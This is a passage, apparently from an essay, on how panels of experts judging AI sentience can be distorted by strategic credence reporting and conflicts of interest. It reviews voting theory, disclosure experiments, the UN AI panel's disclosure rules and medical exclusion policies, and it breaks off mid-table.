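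Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, analysed this kind of vote in general. They had public spending in mind, but their model requires only that there is a range of possible results, that each voter has a favourite and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction, and that voters know one another's preferences.

Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium result is unique and give a way to find it. With equally weighted votes, rank the preferred results from highest to lowest as $b_1\ge b_2\ge\cdots\ge b_n$, and set $b_{n+1}=0$. Find the first position $k$ at which $k/n$ is at least as large as the next preferred result, $b_{k+1}$. The equilibrium mean is then

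$$y^*=\min\left\{b_k,\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}$$

On the invented panel, 1/9 is smaller than Omar's 0.15, so the first position fails. The second position works because 2/9 is larger than the next credence, 0.10. The result is therefore the smaller of 0.15 and 2/9, which is 0.15, as the nine experts found step by step. Everyone who wants a mean higher than $y^*$ reports 1, and everyone who wants a lower one reports 0. Only a person whose preferred result is exactly $y^*$ may report a number between 0 and 1.

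The seven experts who report 0 can't improve matters by organising, either. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) cites a proof that no group of voters can jointly change their votes in a way that benefits every member.

A bigger panel wouldn't necessarily bring the result closer to the honest mean. With two copies of each of the nine experts, the formula still gives 0.15. Renault and Trannoy's later paper works out the limits for a very large group whose honest mean is $\mu$:

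$$1-\sqrt{1-\mu}\ \le\ y^*\ \le\ \sqrt{\mu}$$

If honest reports would average 0.082, strategic reporting could produce a mean anywhere from 0.042 to 0.287, so it could raise the mean much more than lower it. In a large group where higher credences are steadily rarer than lower ones, strategic reporting always raises the mean. People who want a lower mean can only go down to 0, which is already close to their real credence, while people who want a higher mean can go up to 1.

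The log-odds pool has no such equilibrium unless the panel limits the reports. Without limits, Lucy can always add another zero after the decimal point and Hannah another nine. But the limits themselves then influence the verdict. Renault and Trannoy's method also works on the log-odds scale once that scale has a top and a bottom, and for the same nine experts it gives these results:

| Lowest and highest reports allowed | Log-odds pool in equilibrium |
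|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 and 0.9999 | 0.08 |

All three results are above the honest pool of 0.057. With a threshold of 0.10, the panel would declare the system a sentience candidate under the first pair of limits but not under the other two. A convener could easily fail to realise that the number of decimal places on the form could decide the verdict.

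### Objections to the equilibrium

Experts may not want the mean to equal their own credence. An expert who respects her colleagues might treat their credences as evidence and prefer the honest mean to her own figure. If everyone felt that way, nobody would have a reason to misreport. The equilibrium therefore describes a panel whose members have heard each other's arguments and still think the others are wrong. That is quite plausible in a field where some researchers call a rival theory pseudoscience.

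Other members might care only whether the panel reaches its threshold. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, point out that when a regulator's decision depends on a threshold, experts' incentives do too. They mention the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where conflicts of interest have caused several controversies. On the invented panel, a member determined to get precautions would report 1. Her colleagues could not offset her report, so the panel would work like a vote in which one supporter is enough.

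Renault and Trannoy see some merit in the power averaging gives a minority. They compare averaging with majority voting, which in their model produces the median voter's preferred result. On this panel that result would be 0.05, and neither Hannah nor Omar could raise it by exaggerating. Averaging moves the result from 0.05 to 0.15, much closer to what the two of them want.

This makes sense for their main example, where two communities pay taxes and each wants some of the money for its own schools. It is harder to defend for a question of fact, because wanting a higher figure isn't evidence that it is correct. A convener who wanted to give a worried minority extra influence could lower the threshold openly, without making the panel's figure depend on who is willing to exaggerate.

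### How people behave when a group averages their reports

The theory predicts that nearly everyone will report 0 or 1, but laboratory experiments only partly support this. For *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (2021), Puppe and Rollmann had 120 people, mainly students, divide a budget among three projects in groups of five. They assigned each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the participants voted under a rule that averaged their proposals.

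Under that rule, only 5.7% of votes matched the participant's ideal when honesty wasn't the equilibrium strategy. About 36% matched the equilibrium strategy exactly, and 49% came within 10% of it. When participants didn't know the others' ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth as they learned. They did worse when the best strategy was hard to work out, as it can be with three projects. Strategic reporting is easier on a panel that reports a single probability, because a member only needs to know whether the mean will be above or below the figure she wants.

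An earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori found less distortion. Renault and Trannoy report that its participants didn't strongly misrepresent their preferences and that the results fell between the honest and strategic outcomes. Even this smaller distortion could change a verdict. If every member of the invented panel moved halfway from the honest report to the equilibrium one, the mean would be 0.116, still above the threshold.

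Members of a sentience panel would probably be more honest than these students. The students had no real opinion to misrepresent, only an ideal that the researchers had given them, and the rules invited them to pursue it. A scientist who reports a false credence is deceiving her colleagues about a matter of fact, and many would refuse to do that. The students also had several rounds in which to learn that exaggeration works, whereas an expert might report only once. But some panels show members the group's result and then let them revise their reports, which would give them a similar chance to learn this.

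### Telling sincere extremes from strategic ones

In the equilibrium, the convener of the invented panel receives one report of 1, one of 0.35 and seven of 0, although none of the experts is certain either way and no real credence is above 0.25. She might conclude that most of them are certain the system isn't sentient and that one is certain it is. The false reports change the mean and also misrepresent how much the experts disagree.

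She might then decide to distrust any report near 0 or 1, but some experts sincerely hold such credences. A supporter of integrated information theory could honestly report a figure near 0 for any chatbot, and Richard Dawkins one near 1 for Claude. Another expert might have a credence of 0.003 but write 0 because the form allows only two decimal places. The log-odds pool would then give 0 as the panel's result.

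Real uses of averaging present the same difficulty. French companies must pay a training tax but can choose which schools and training programmes receive the money, so the overall division is a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy note that companies, especially small ones, typically support just one institution, and see this as consistent with their theory. But a small company might sincerely want to help only the school that trains its staff, or might want to avoid extra paperwork.

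Sincere and strategic panels can submit identical reports. If one expert is certain that a system is sentient and the other eight are certain that it isn't, their honest reports are one 1 and eight 0s, with a mean of 0.111. Nobody gains by misreporting, because everyone who wants to move the mean is already reporting the most extreme credence possible. The same nine reports could come from a panel of moderate experts who were all exaggerating.

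An extreme figure deserves less suspicion when more experts sincerely hold extreme credences. Suppose 10 of 100 experts are strategic and always report a figure near 0 or 1. If 9 of the 90 honest experts hold extreme credences, 19 people report extremes, and nearly half of them are honest. If 27 do, almost three-quarters of the 37 people reporting extremes are honest. These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI sentience.

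A strategic report doesn't have to be extreme. If the other eight members of the nine-expert panel are honest, Lucy can push the panel's result over the threshold by reporting 0.17, which is seventeen times her real credence but lower than Hannah's honest 0.25. A convener who questioned only the member with the highest figure would question Hannah instead of Lucy.

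## What disclosing an interest achieves

A convener who can't tell honest reports from strategic ones can at least find out which members have a reason to misreport. Asking members to declare their interests takes little effort and keeps every expert on the panel, which matters when there are so few. But a panel that averages its members' credences gives a developer's consultant the same weight whether or not she has declared her fees. Disclosure helps only if it leads her to report differently or leads somebody else to treat her report differently.

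### What a declaration should list

Most declaration forms come from medicine and focus on money from companies. A form for a sentience panel would also have to cover ties to funders, causes and access to developers' models, because a member's career can depend on any of these.

| Interest | What the member would state | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, consultancy and speaking fees from AI developers, in broad bands | Past five years |
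| Shares | Shares, options and other investments in developers, including a partner's | Current |
| Grants | Who funds her research on AI or consciousness | Past five years, plus pending applications |
| Access to models | Unreleased models, internal documents or free computing, and any conditions attached | Past five years |
| Employment sought | Applications to developers, funders and advocacy groups, and talks with them about jobs | Past year, and until the panel reports |
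| Advocacy roles | Posts in organisations that campaign for or against concern for AI systems | Past five years |
| Published positions | Her main statements on whether AI systems can be sentient | Whole career |

The periods are only a suggestion. Five years would cover most of the short history of paid work on AI welfare. Published positions need no time limit, because a theorist can stay committed to a claim long after a consultancy would have ended.

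Access to models is an interest that is easy to overlook. A researcher who studies unreleased systems needs the developer's goodwill for her next paper, even if the company has never paid her. She should declare that access, and also whether the company can review her results before she publishes them.

The form should also ask which verdict would benefit the member. AI developers can gain from either verdict, so a reader who knows only that a member owns shares in a developer can't tell which way to correct her report. The member may not know either, and should be free to write that. The form should also explicitly identify any conflict of interest. The Microsoft paper on seemingly conscious AI named its authors' employer but left readers to infer the conflict.

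The convener needs the disclosure before appointing anyone, the other members need it before they discuss the evidence, and the public needs it along with the verdict. They don't all need every detail. A member could lose her current job if her application for another were published, so only the convener or an outside auditor should see it.

### Why a listener can't simply subtract the bias

It seems a reader who knew a member's bias could correct for it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) examined this idea in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an adviser knows something her listener doesn't, and the listener knows exactly how her interests differ from his.

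Suppose Ruth has examined an AI system and her evidence supports a figure $x$. The panel's client wants to adopt $x$, but Ruth would like him to adopt $x+b$, and both of them know $b$. If $b$ is 0.05, he might subtract 0.05 from whatever she reports. Ruth expects that, so she adds 0.10. He expects that and subtracts 0.10, and so on, so no exact figure from Ruth is believable.

A panelist with an interest can still convey something if she speaks in broad terms. If her credence is low and she can only call it "low", "middling" or "high", then "middling" may suggest a higher figure than even she would like, in which case she will truthfully choose "low".

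To find out how broad the terms must be, assume that every value of $x$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and that both people dislike errors in proportion to their square. Let $a_0=0<a_1<\cdots<a_N=1$ be the boundaries between the ranges that Ruth's words stand for. When the client hears a word, he adopts the midpoint of its range. If $x$ falls exactly on a boundary $a_i$, Ruth must be indifferent between the two words, so the figure she would like has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

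$$a_i+b=\frac12\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2}+\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$a_{i+1}-a_i=(a_i-a_{i-1})+4b$$

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by $4b$. All $N$ ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, which is possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

The table gives the most informative outcome for several sizes of bias. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the client's figure and $x$.

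| Ruth's bias *b* | Ranges she can distinguish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Seven, from 0–0.02 up to 0.74–1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47 and 0.47–1 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0–0.30 and 0.30–1 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0–0.10 and 0.10–1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.29 |

A bias of 0.05 reduces what Ruth can convey of her evidence to three possible messages, and at 0.25 the client learns nothing from her. Knowing the bias keeps him from being wrong in a predictable direction, but he still can't recover the evidence she no longer has a reason to reveal.

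Disclosure can reduce the amount of information a panel gets. A client who believed Ruth and knew nothing about her bias would do better in this respect. She would add only 0.05, because he would then adopt exactly the figure she wanted, and he would be wrong by only that much. This doesn't justify secrecy, because a push of 0.05 could take a panel past its threshold, and several members might push the same way.

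The ranges also show which reports deserve more trust. If Ruth's bias is 0.20 and she calls the figure low, the client learns that it is below 0.10, but if she calls it high, it could be almost anything. A low credence from a known advocate of AI welfare is therefore stronger evidence than a high one. For an employee whose company clearly wants a low verdict, a high credence is stronger evidence.

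People seem to be more honest than the model assumes. In Cai and Wang's (2006) *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, students played a version of the model, and advisers revealed more, and listeners relied on them more, than the theory predicted. But a real panel would rarely know the size of a member's bias, and sometimes not even its direction.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a listener always gains from consulting two experts in turn, rather than one, if their biases are opposed, and never gains if both are biased in the same direction. This supports using declarations of interest to choose a balanced panel as well as to interpret its reports.

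### Coins in a jar

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked some participants, the estimators, to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, and paid them more for accurate estimates. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Other participants acted as advisers, who could study the jars closely and each sent an estimator a suggested value.

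Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator's figure was high, and the researchers disclosed this to only some of the estimators. The average results, to the nearest dollar, were as follows:

| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Advice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
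| A high estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by about $4 more. Estimators settled about $6 below the disclosed advice, compared with $3 below the undisclosed advice, but the extra $3 discount didn't make up for the added exaggeration. The estimators who knew about the conflict made less accurate estimates and earned less, while their advisers earned more.

The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, as Ruth does. They may also have felt it was fairer to mislead someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues found support for both explanations. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. A sentience panel could easily do this by publishing separate aggregates for members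 with and without a declared stake in the verdict.

Not every experiment has found that disclosure backfires. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deception and mistrust were about equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers didn't consider deceiving a forewarned listener any more acceptable. The game differed from the jar task, so this wasn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the harm depends on the setting. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser.

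Bad advice would be hard to punish on a sentience panel, because nobody can check a credence the way an estimator can count the coins afterwards and discover that his adviser misled him. Scientists would probably feel more moral pressure than participants in a coin experiment, because they would be deceiving colleagues they know. The dollar amounts from the jar study are therefore a poor guide to how far a panel member would exaggerate. The more relevant finding is that people who know about a bias still don't correct for it enough, and readers of a panel's verdict would have even less to guide them than the estimators did.

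### Pressure on the person who receives the advice

Disclosure can also make biased advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries, one clearly better than the other, after hearing from an adviser who would gain if they chose the worse one. When advisers disclosed this interest, people trusted their advice less but were more likely to follow it. Rejecting the advice would have looked like an accusation of dishonesty, and some people felt they should help the adviser once they knew what she wanted.

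The effect weakened when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A panel's convener could create all of these conditions by circulating written declarations before the meeting, collecting credences privately and letting members revise them after the discussion. If a senior theorist instead announces at the start of the meeting that she advises a developer, a junior colleague who disputes her reading of the evidence may seem to be calling her corrupt.

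Professional norms also seem to matter. Sah (2019) reports in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers had been thinking about their duty to put clients first, but tended to backfire where self-interest was more acceptable. Sentience panels have no tradition like doctors' long-established duty to patients, so a convener would have to state the panelists' duty, perhaps on the disclosure form.

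Disclosure may do the most good before anyone gives advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Many turned down the conflicting incentive when they had to disclose it. Similarly, a consciousness researcher who hoped to join a panel might refuse a developer's consultancy if she knew the fee would be public. She can't give up a theory she has defended for twenty years, so this benefit applies mostly to money and jobs.

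Experts' responses to one another's declarations are harder to predict. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary named an industry sponsor, even if the trial's methods were rigorous. But in *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, John and colleagues (2019) showed authors' declarations to some of a medical journal's peer reviewers and found that this made no significant difference to their ratings of the papers. Members of a sentience panel might therefore discount a declared interest too much or ignore it.

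### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations has faced these questions on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They write reports by consensus and don't combine credences, but they come from the same industry-funded field as many potential members of a sentience panel.

Diplomats strengthened the disclosure rule while negotiating the panel's terms in 2025. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, from June, "encourages" candidates to disclose all "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. The third revision, dated 24 June, "requires" disclosure but drops the words "actual, potential and perceived". The fourth revision, dated 17 July, keeps both changes, as does resolution 79/325, which the General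 Assembly adopted on 26 August as *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The new verb made disclosure compulsory, but the missing words may have narrowed what members must disclose. The resolution still covers financial, professional and personal interests that "may affect impartiality or independence", which would include potential conflicts. It is less clear whether a member must declare a tie that she considers harmless but an outsider might find suspicious.

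Members must disclose conflicts when they are nominated and continue to do so after they are appointed. No more than two members may share an affiliation, which prevents one company from filling the panel with its staff. Voluntary contributions to the panel must be public, a condition that first appeared in the June revision with the compulsory wording. But the resolution does not require members' declarations to be published. It also leaves open who reads them and what happens when a member declares a conflict.

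Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. As a result, the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out its rules of procedure. Governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but Oweke questions whether this is achievable, since four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

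The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A form that asked only about companies wouldn't reveal this kind of conflict. A government that hopes to lead in AI, or fears falling behind, could also have a stake in a verdict on AI sentience.

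Funding was uncertain from the beginning. The resolution told the secretary-general, António Guterres, to support the panel from existing resources. When he announced the proposed members, a journalist asked how an organisation that was running out of money could support the panel. He replied that he was sure there would be many possibilities for finding funds, according to the United Nations transcript. By July, the panel's named donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund.

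The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names the donors on its last page. Its opening list of members gives their countries but not their employers. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page adds professional details, such as co-chair Yoshua Bengio's role as co-president of LawZero, but affiliations don't reveal members' shares or fees.

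A week after the report's planned release, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised these arrangements in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the report did not declare individual members' interests. It also did not state the amounts of the donations, their conditions, or how they were split between money and help in kind. The researchers stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

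Tucker and colleagues were also concerned about the report's priorities. They don't doubt the panel members' integrity, but they point out that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research agendas of some of the most prominent members. Readers can't tell whether this emphasis reflects the evidence or the choice of members. Because the interest is intellectual, publishing every member's income wouldn't settle the matter, but an account of how the panel chose its topics might.

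Their article illustrates how hard it is to find a critic without ties of her own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating the panel. The website that published the article, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers know both facts because the article discloses them.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that this helps to keep their advice impartial. UN staff don't direct the scientific work, and the findings don't need UN approval. The FAQ also says that every member has promised not to accept instructions from a government or anyone else.

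These assurances mainly address outside control, but a member whose employer sells AI systems doesn't need instructions to know what would suit the company. The assurances also don't meet the demand for published declarations, since outsiders still can't see what members disclosed to the UN. Co-chair Maria Ressa was more direct, telling the General Assembly in June that the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table", according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

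The dispute grew in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN has acknowledged conflicts. Such an acknowledgement wouldn't mean that money had changed the report, but the episode shows what can happen when journalists find a tie before the panel has published it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that such allegations can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

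### How older institutions handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare the UN's approach with three established systems. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, is the most open. It publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and experts have to update them every year. The declaration form separates current interests from those of the past three years.

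The World Health Organization asks its experts to declare their interests from the past four years and those of close family. Before a guideline meeting, it publishes the proposed experts' names and short biographies so that the public can comment. The finished guideline normally summarises the declared interests, but readers don't get the completed declaration forms.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual disclosure forms confidential and has a committee to deal with conflicts. Its policy doesn't treat a strongly held view as a conflict of interest if the author has nothing personal to gain from it. The organisation tries to handle such views by including different perspectives in each author team.

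| Institution | What outsiders can see | Main drawback for a sentience panel |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Each expert's declaration | May deter people who value their privacy |
| World Health Organization | Names in advance, then a summary of interests | A summary may leave out the detail that matters |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | The policy, but not the individual forms | Outsiders have to trust the committee |
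| UN panel on AI | Members' names and affiliations, and the panel's donors | Outsiders can't see what members disclosed |

Tucker and colleagues recommend published itemised declarations, a standing committee and rules on recusal for the UN panel. The European Union already goes beyond disclosure for its own panel of AI experts, whose members must declare their interests and can't work for an AI provider (*Scientific panel of independent experts*, 2025).

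A sentience panel would do best to publish financial interests in full, as the European Medicines Agency does. The panel would have few members, and one member's credence could decide the verdict, so a summary such as "two members declared industry funding" would be of little use. Readers would need to know which two, and what credences they had reported. If the panel kept credences anonymous, it could still publish everyone's declarations, along with separate aggregate credences for members with and without a stake.

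Confidentiality makes more sense for pending job applications and family matters. The climate panel's approach to sincere views would also work for theorists, as long as they published their positions.

These disclosure systems all depend on members filling in the form honestly. In the United States, drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database called Open Payments, so anyone can compare a doctor's declaration with the companies' records. AI developers have no similar duty to report payments to consciousness researchers. A convener could ask every developer with a stake in the verdict for a list of its payments, grants and job offers to panel members, and compare these lists with the members' declarations before the panel meets.

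## Excluding and limiting experts with a stake

A convener who knows her candidates' stakes can leave some of them off the panel or let them do only part of its work. Either choice may reduce bias, but it also deprives the panel of some knowledge. Medical bodies have tried most of the possible restrictions, and researchers have studied whether removing experts with conflicts would have changed the votes of US drug advisory committees.

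### Degrees of exclusion

The restrictions differ in how much influence they leave the expert:

| Restriction | What the expert can still do |
|---|---|
| The convener doesn't appoint her | Comment in public, like anyone else |
| The convener caps the share of members with conflicts | Everything, if she gets one of the places |
| She can't chair the panel | Discuss the evidence and report a credence |
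| She gives evidence but has no vote | Shape what the voting members know |
| She withdraws when the panel judges one system or one developer | Everything on other systems |

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) combines several of these. Members of a guideline panel should have no conflicts "whenever possible". If the panel needs specialists who have conflicts, they should be a minority, and none should chair it. Members should sell any investments that the guideline could affect, and funders should have no role in developing the guideline. Experts with conflicts and unique knowledge can still advise the panel as consultants or review its drafts.

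Other medical bodies set different limits. At the time, two American heart associations let half of a committee's members have relationships with industry but barred those members from voting on the relevant recommendations. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* found 18 guideline manuals that sort conflicts into categories. Eleven of them sort by severity, which determines whether the member takes part fully, partly or not at all.

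The Institute of Medicine's cap suits a group that decides by consensus or majority vote. It would do little to protect a sentience panel that averages credences, because one member out of nine can raise the mean above a threshold of 0.10 by reporting 1. The rule about chairs is more useful. A chair can frame the question and decide whose evidence gets the most time, and if she also helps choose the members, she can pick people who share her outlook. *Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* calls this "committee stacking" and warns that it can spread a leader's bias to members who have no financial ties.

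A panel loses the least knowledge when it recuses experts only from the questions in which they have a stake. The coordinators of a German throat-cancer guideline, *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, had conflicts on only two of its sections and abstained from voting on those. A sentience panel that judged many systems could ask a developer's consultant not to judge that developer's products. But the consultant would also have a stake in the verdict on a rival chatbot built in the same way, because if the panel decided that one chatbot's computations were enough for sentience, it would be hard to reach a different verdict on the other.

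### Restricting theorists as strictly as shareholders

People disagree about whether an intellectual interest counts as a conflict. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues think it does, and in 2010 they proposed restricting members with important intellectual conflicts as strictly as those with important financial ones. The Institute of Medicine describes their plan, in which a methodologist without conflicts has final responsibility for summarising the evidence and rating its quality. Clinical experts with milder conflicts can still help write the recommendations.

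The American College of Chest Physicians applied this policy to the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. Panellists with a "primary" conflict of either kind could not help decide on the affected recommendation. "Secondary" conflicts carried no restriction. Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues analysed the declarations of 102 panellists on 431 recommendations in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*. On at least one recommendation, 37 panellists had a primary intellectual conflict but no primary financial one. A policy covering only financial conflicts would have let them decide on those recommendations. Only 63 recommendations (15%) had a panellist in this position, and most people could step aside a few times and still contribute to the rest of the guideline.

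A sentience panel usually has one question to answer, so a theorist who withdraws from that question has nothing left to do. According to *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society*, a committee member who wrote a paper the guidelines rely on doesn't vote. On a sentience panel, the same rule would take the vote away from every scientist whose theory supplied one of the tests.

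Recusal is also hard to enforce when votes are anonymous. Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013) reported in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy* that panellists on the blood-clot guidelines often ignored the restriction in anonymous votes. A panel that collects credences anonymously would have to avoid sending forms to recused members.

### How US drug advisers vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Members report their financial interests before each meeting, and the FDA can exclude a member with a conflict or grant her a waiver if it needs her expertise.

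*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting expert declared a conflict at 73% of them, but recusals were rare. In the 76 meetings about particular drugs where votes could be analysed, experts with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than experts without one at the same meeting (relative risk 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17).

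Oddly, the clearest effect was that panel members with ties to a drug's competitors were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. For members with ties to the drug's own maker, the relative risk was 0.74, but the researchers had only 11 usable meetings and the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the real effect could go either way. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry as a whole.

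They also recalculated the votes as if every expert with a conflict had stayed away. (The Institute of Medicine's report describes these as actual recusals, but they were hypothetical.) The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and unchanged at 4, but the recalculation reversed no recommendations. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because the calculation included unanimous votes. If a committee votes ten to nothing for a drug, removing any three members cuts the margin to seven, whether or not they had conflicts.

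Excluding experts with conflicts can still change the result of a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the study period, experts who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for experts without conflicts. Without the conflicted experts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

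A much larger study separated experts with ties to one company from those with ties to several. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a vote for the drug's sponsor with the odds among members who had no ties. The last column converts them into percentages, on the assumption that 60% of members without ties vote for the sponsor:

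| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (*p* = 0.03) | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (*p* = 0.48) | 64% |
| Advisory board seat, sponsor only | 4.97 (*p* = 0.005) | 88% |

The second row matches her later estimate of about 10 percentage points, presented at a conference covered in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. Members with ties to both sides didn't differ detectably from members with none. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* adds that people who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than others to support the sponsor.

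Neither study can show that the money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, and those doctors would vote for it with or without a fee. If so, excluding them would remove sincere supporters. The studies also have no independent measure of the right vote, so they can't show whether members with ties judged the drugs less accurately than their colleagues did.

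Other researchers have found little or no effect. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covered 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time, compared with 62.6% for experts without conflicts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Removing everyone with a conflict would have changed five results, three in the drug's favour and two against it.

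Both sides of this research also have interests. The 2006 study came from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. The Searle institute's board of overseers included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and some board members commented on the 2013 report. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

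### When Congress restricted conflicts

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, which made it much harder for experts with conflicts to serve on its committees. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise then dropped sharply. Votes for approval rose, whereas critics of the old system, who had feared that conflicts were making committees too lenient, would have expected them to fall. Other things may have changed after 2007, including the drugs under review, so the law may not explain the whole increase, but this is the nearest thing to a real test of exclusion.

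Congress removed the cap in 2012. Recusals remain uncommon, at least on the committees that review opioids. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 15 recusals and one waiver among 496 invitations to those committees' meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

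These numbers can't be converted into an effect on credences, because drug advisers cast yes-or-no votes. The finding about multiple ties may not apply to AI sentience panels either. A drug's sponsor and its competitors usually want opposite results, so an expert paid by both has less reason to favour either. But AI developers may all want to avoid costly duties to their models, so a researcher with contracts from four of them could have a stronger interest in a low credence than a researcher with one.

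### What a sentience panel would lose

Lurie and colleagues suggest that panels largely free of conflicts are feasible, since at 7 of the FDA's 16 committees, experts had conflicts in 20% or less of their appearances. Such panels may be harder to assemble for AI sentience, which has far fewer specialists than medicine.

A ban on developers' employees would exclude few experts, since only two of the 67 people in Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey worked in industry. But it would exclude people who know how a system was trained to talk about itself, which tests the company abandoned, and whether a surprising answer comes from the model or from an instruction the company added.

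A ban that extended to grants would exclude many more academics, probably including some of the people behind *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which grew out of a project that Anthropic supported. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* advises against barring all conflicted doctors for a similar reason, because people who helped run the studies may know things about their design that nobody else can supply.

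Exclusion can also change the verdict even when every candidate is honest. Suppose there are ten qualified candidates, with credences of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 that a system is sentient. The action threshold is a mean of 0.10. The convener considers two rules, each of which would exclude four people:

| Rule | Credences excluded | Mean of the rest | Median of the rest |
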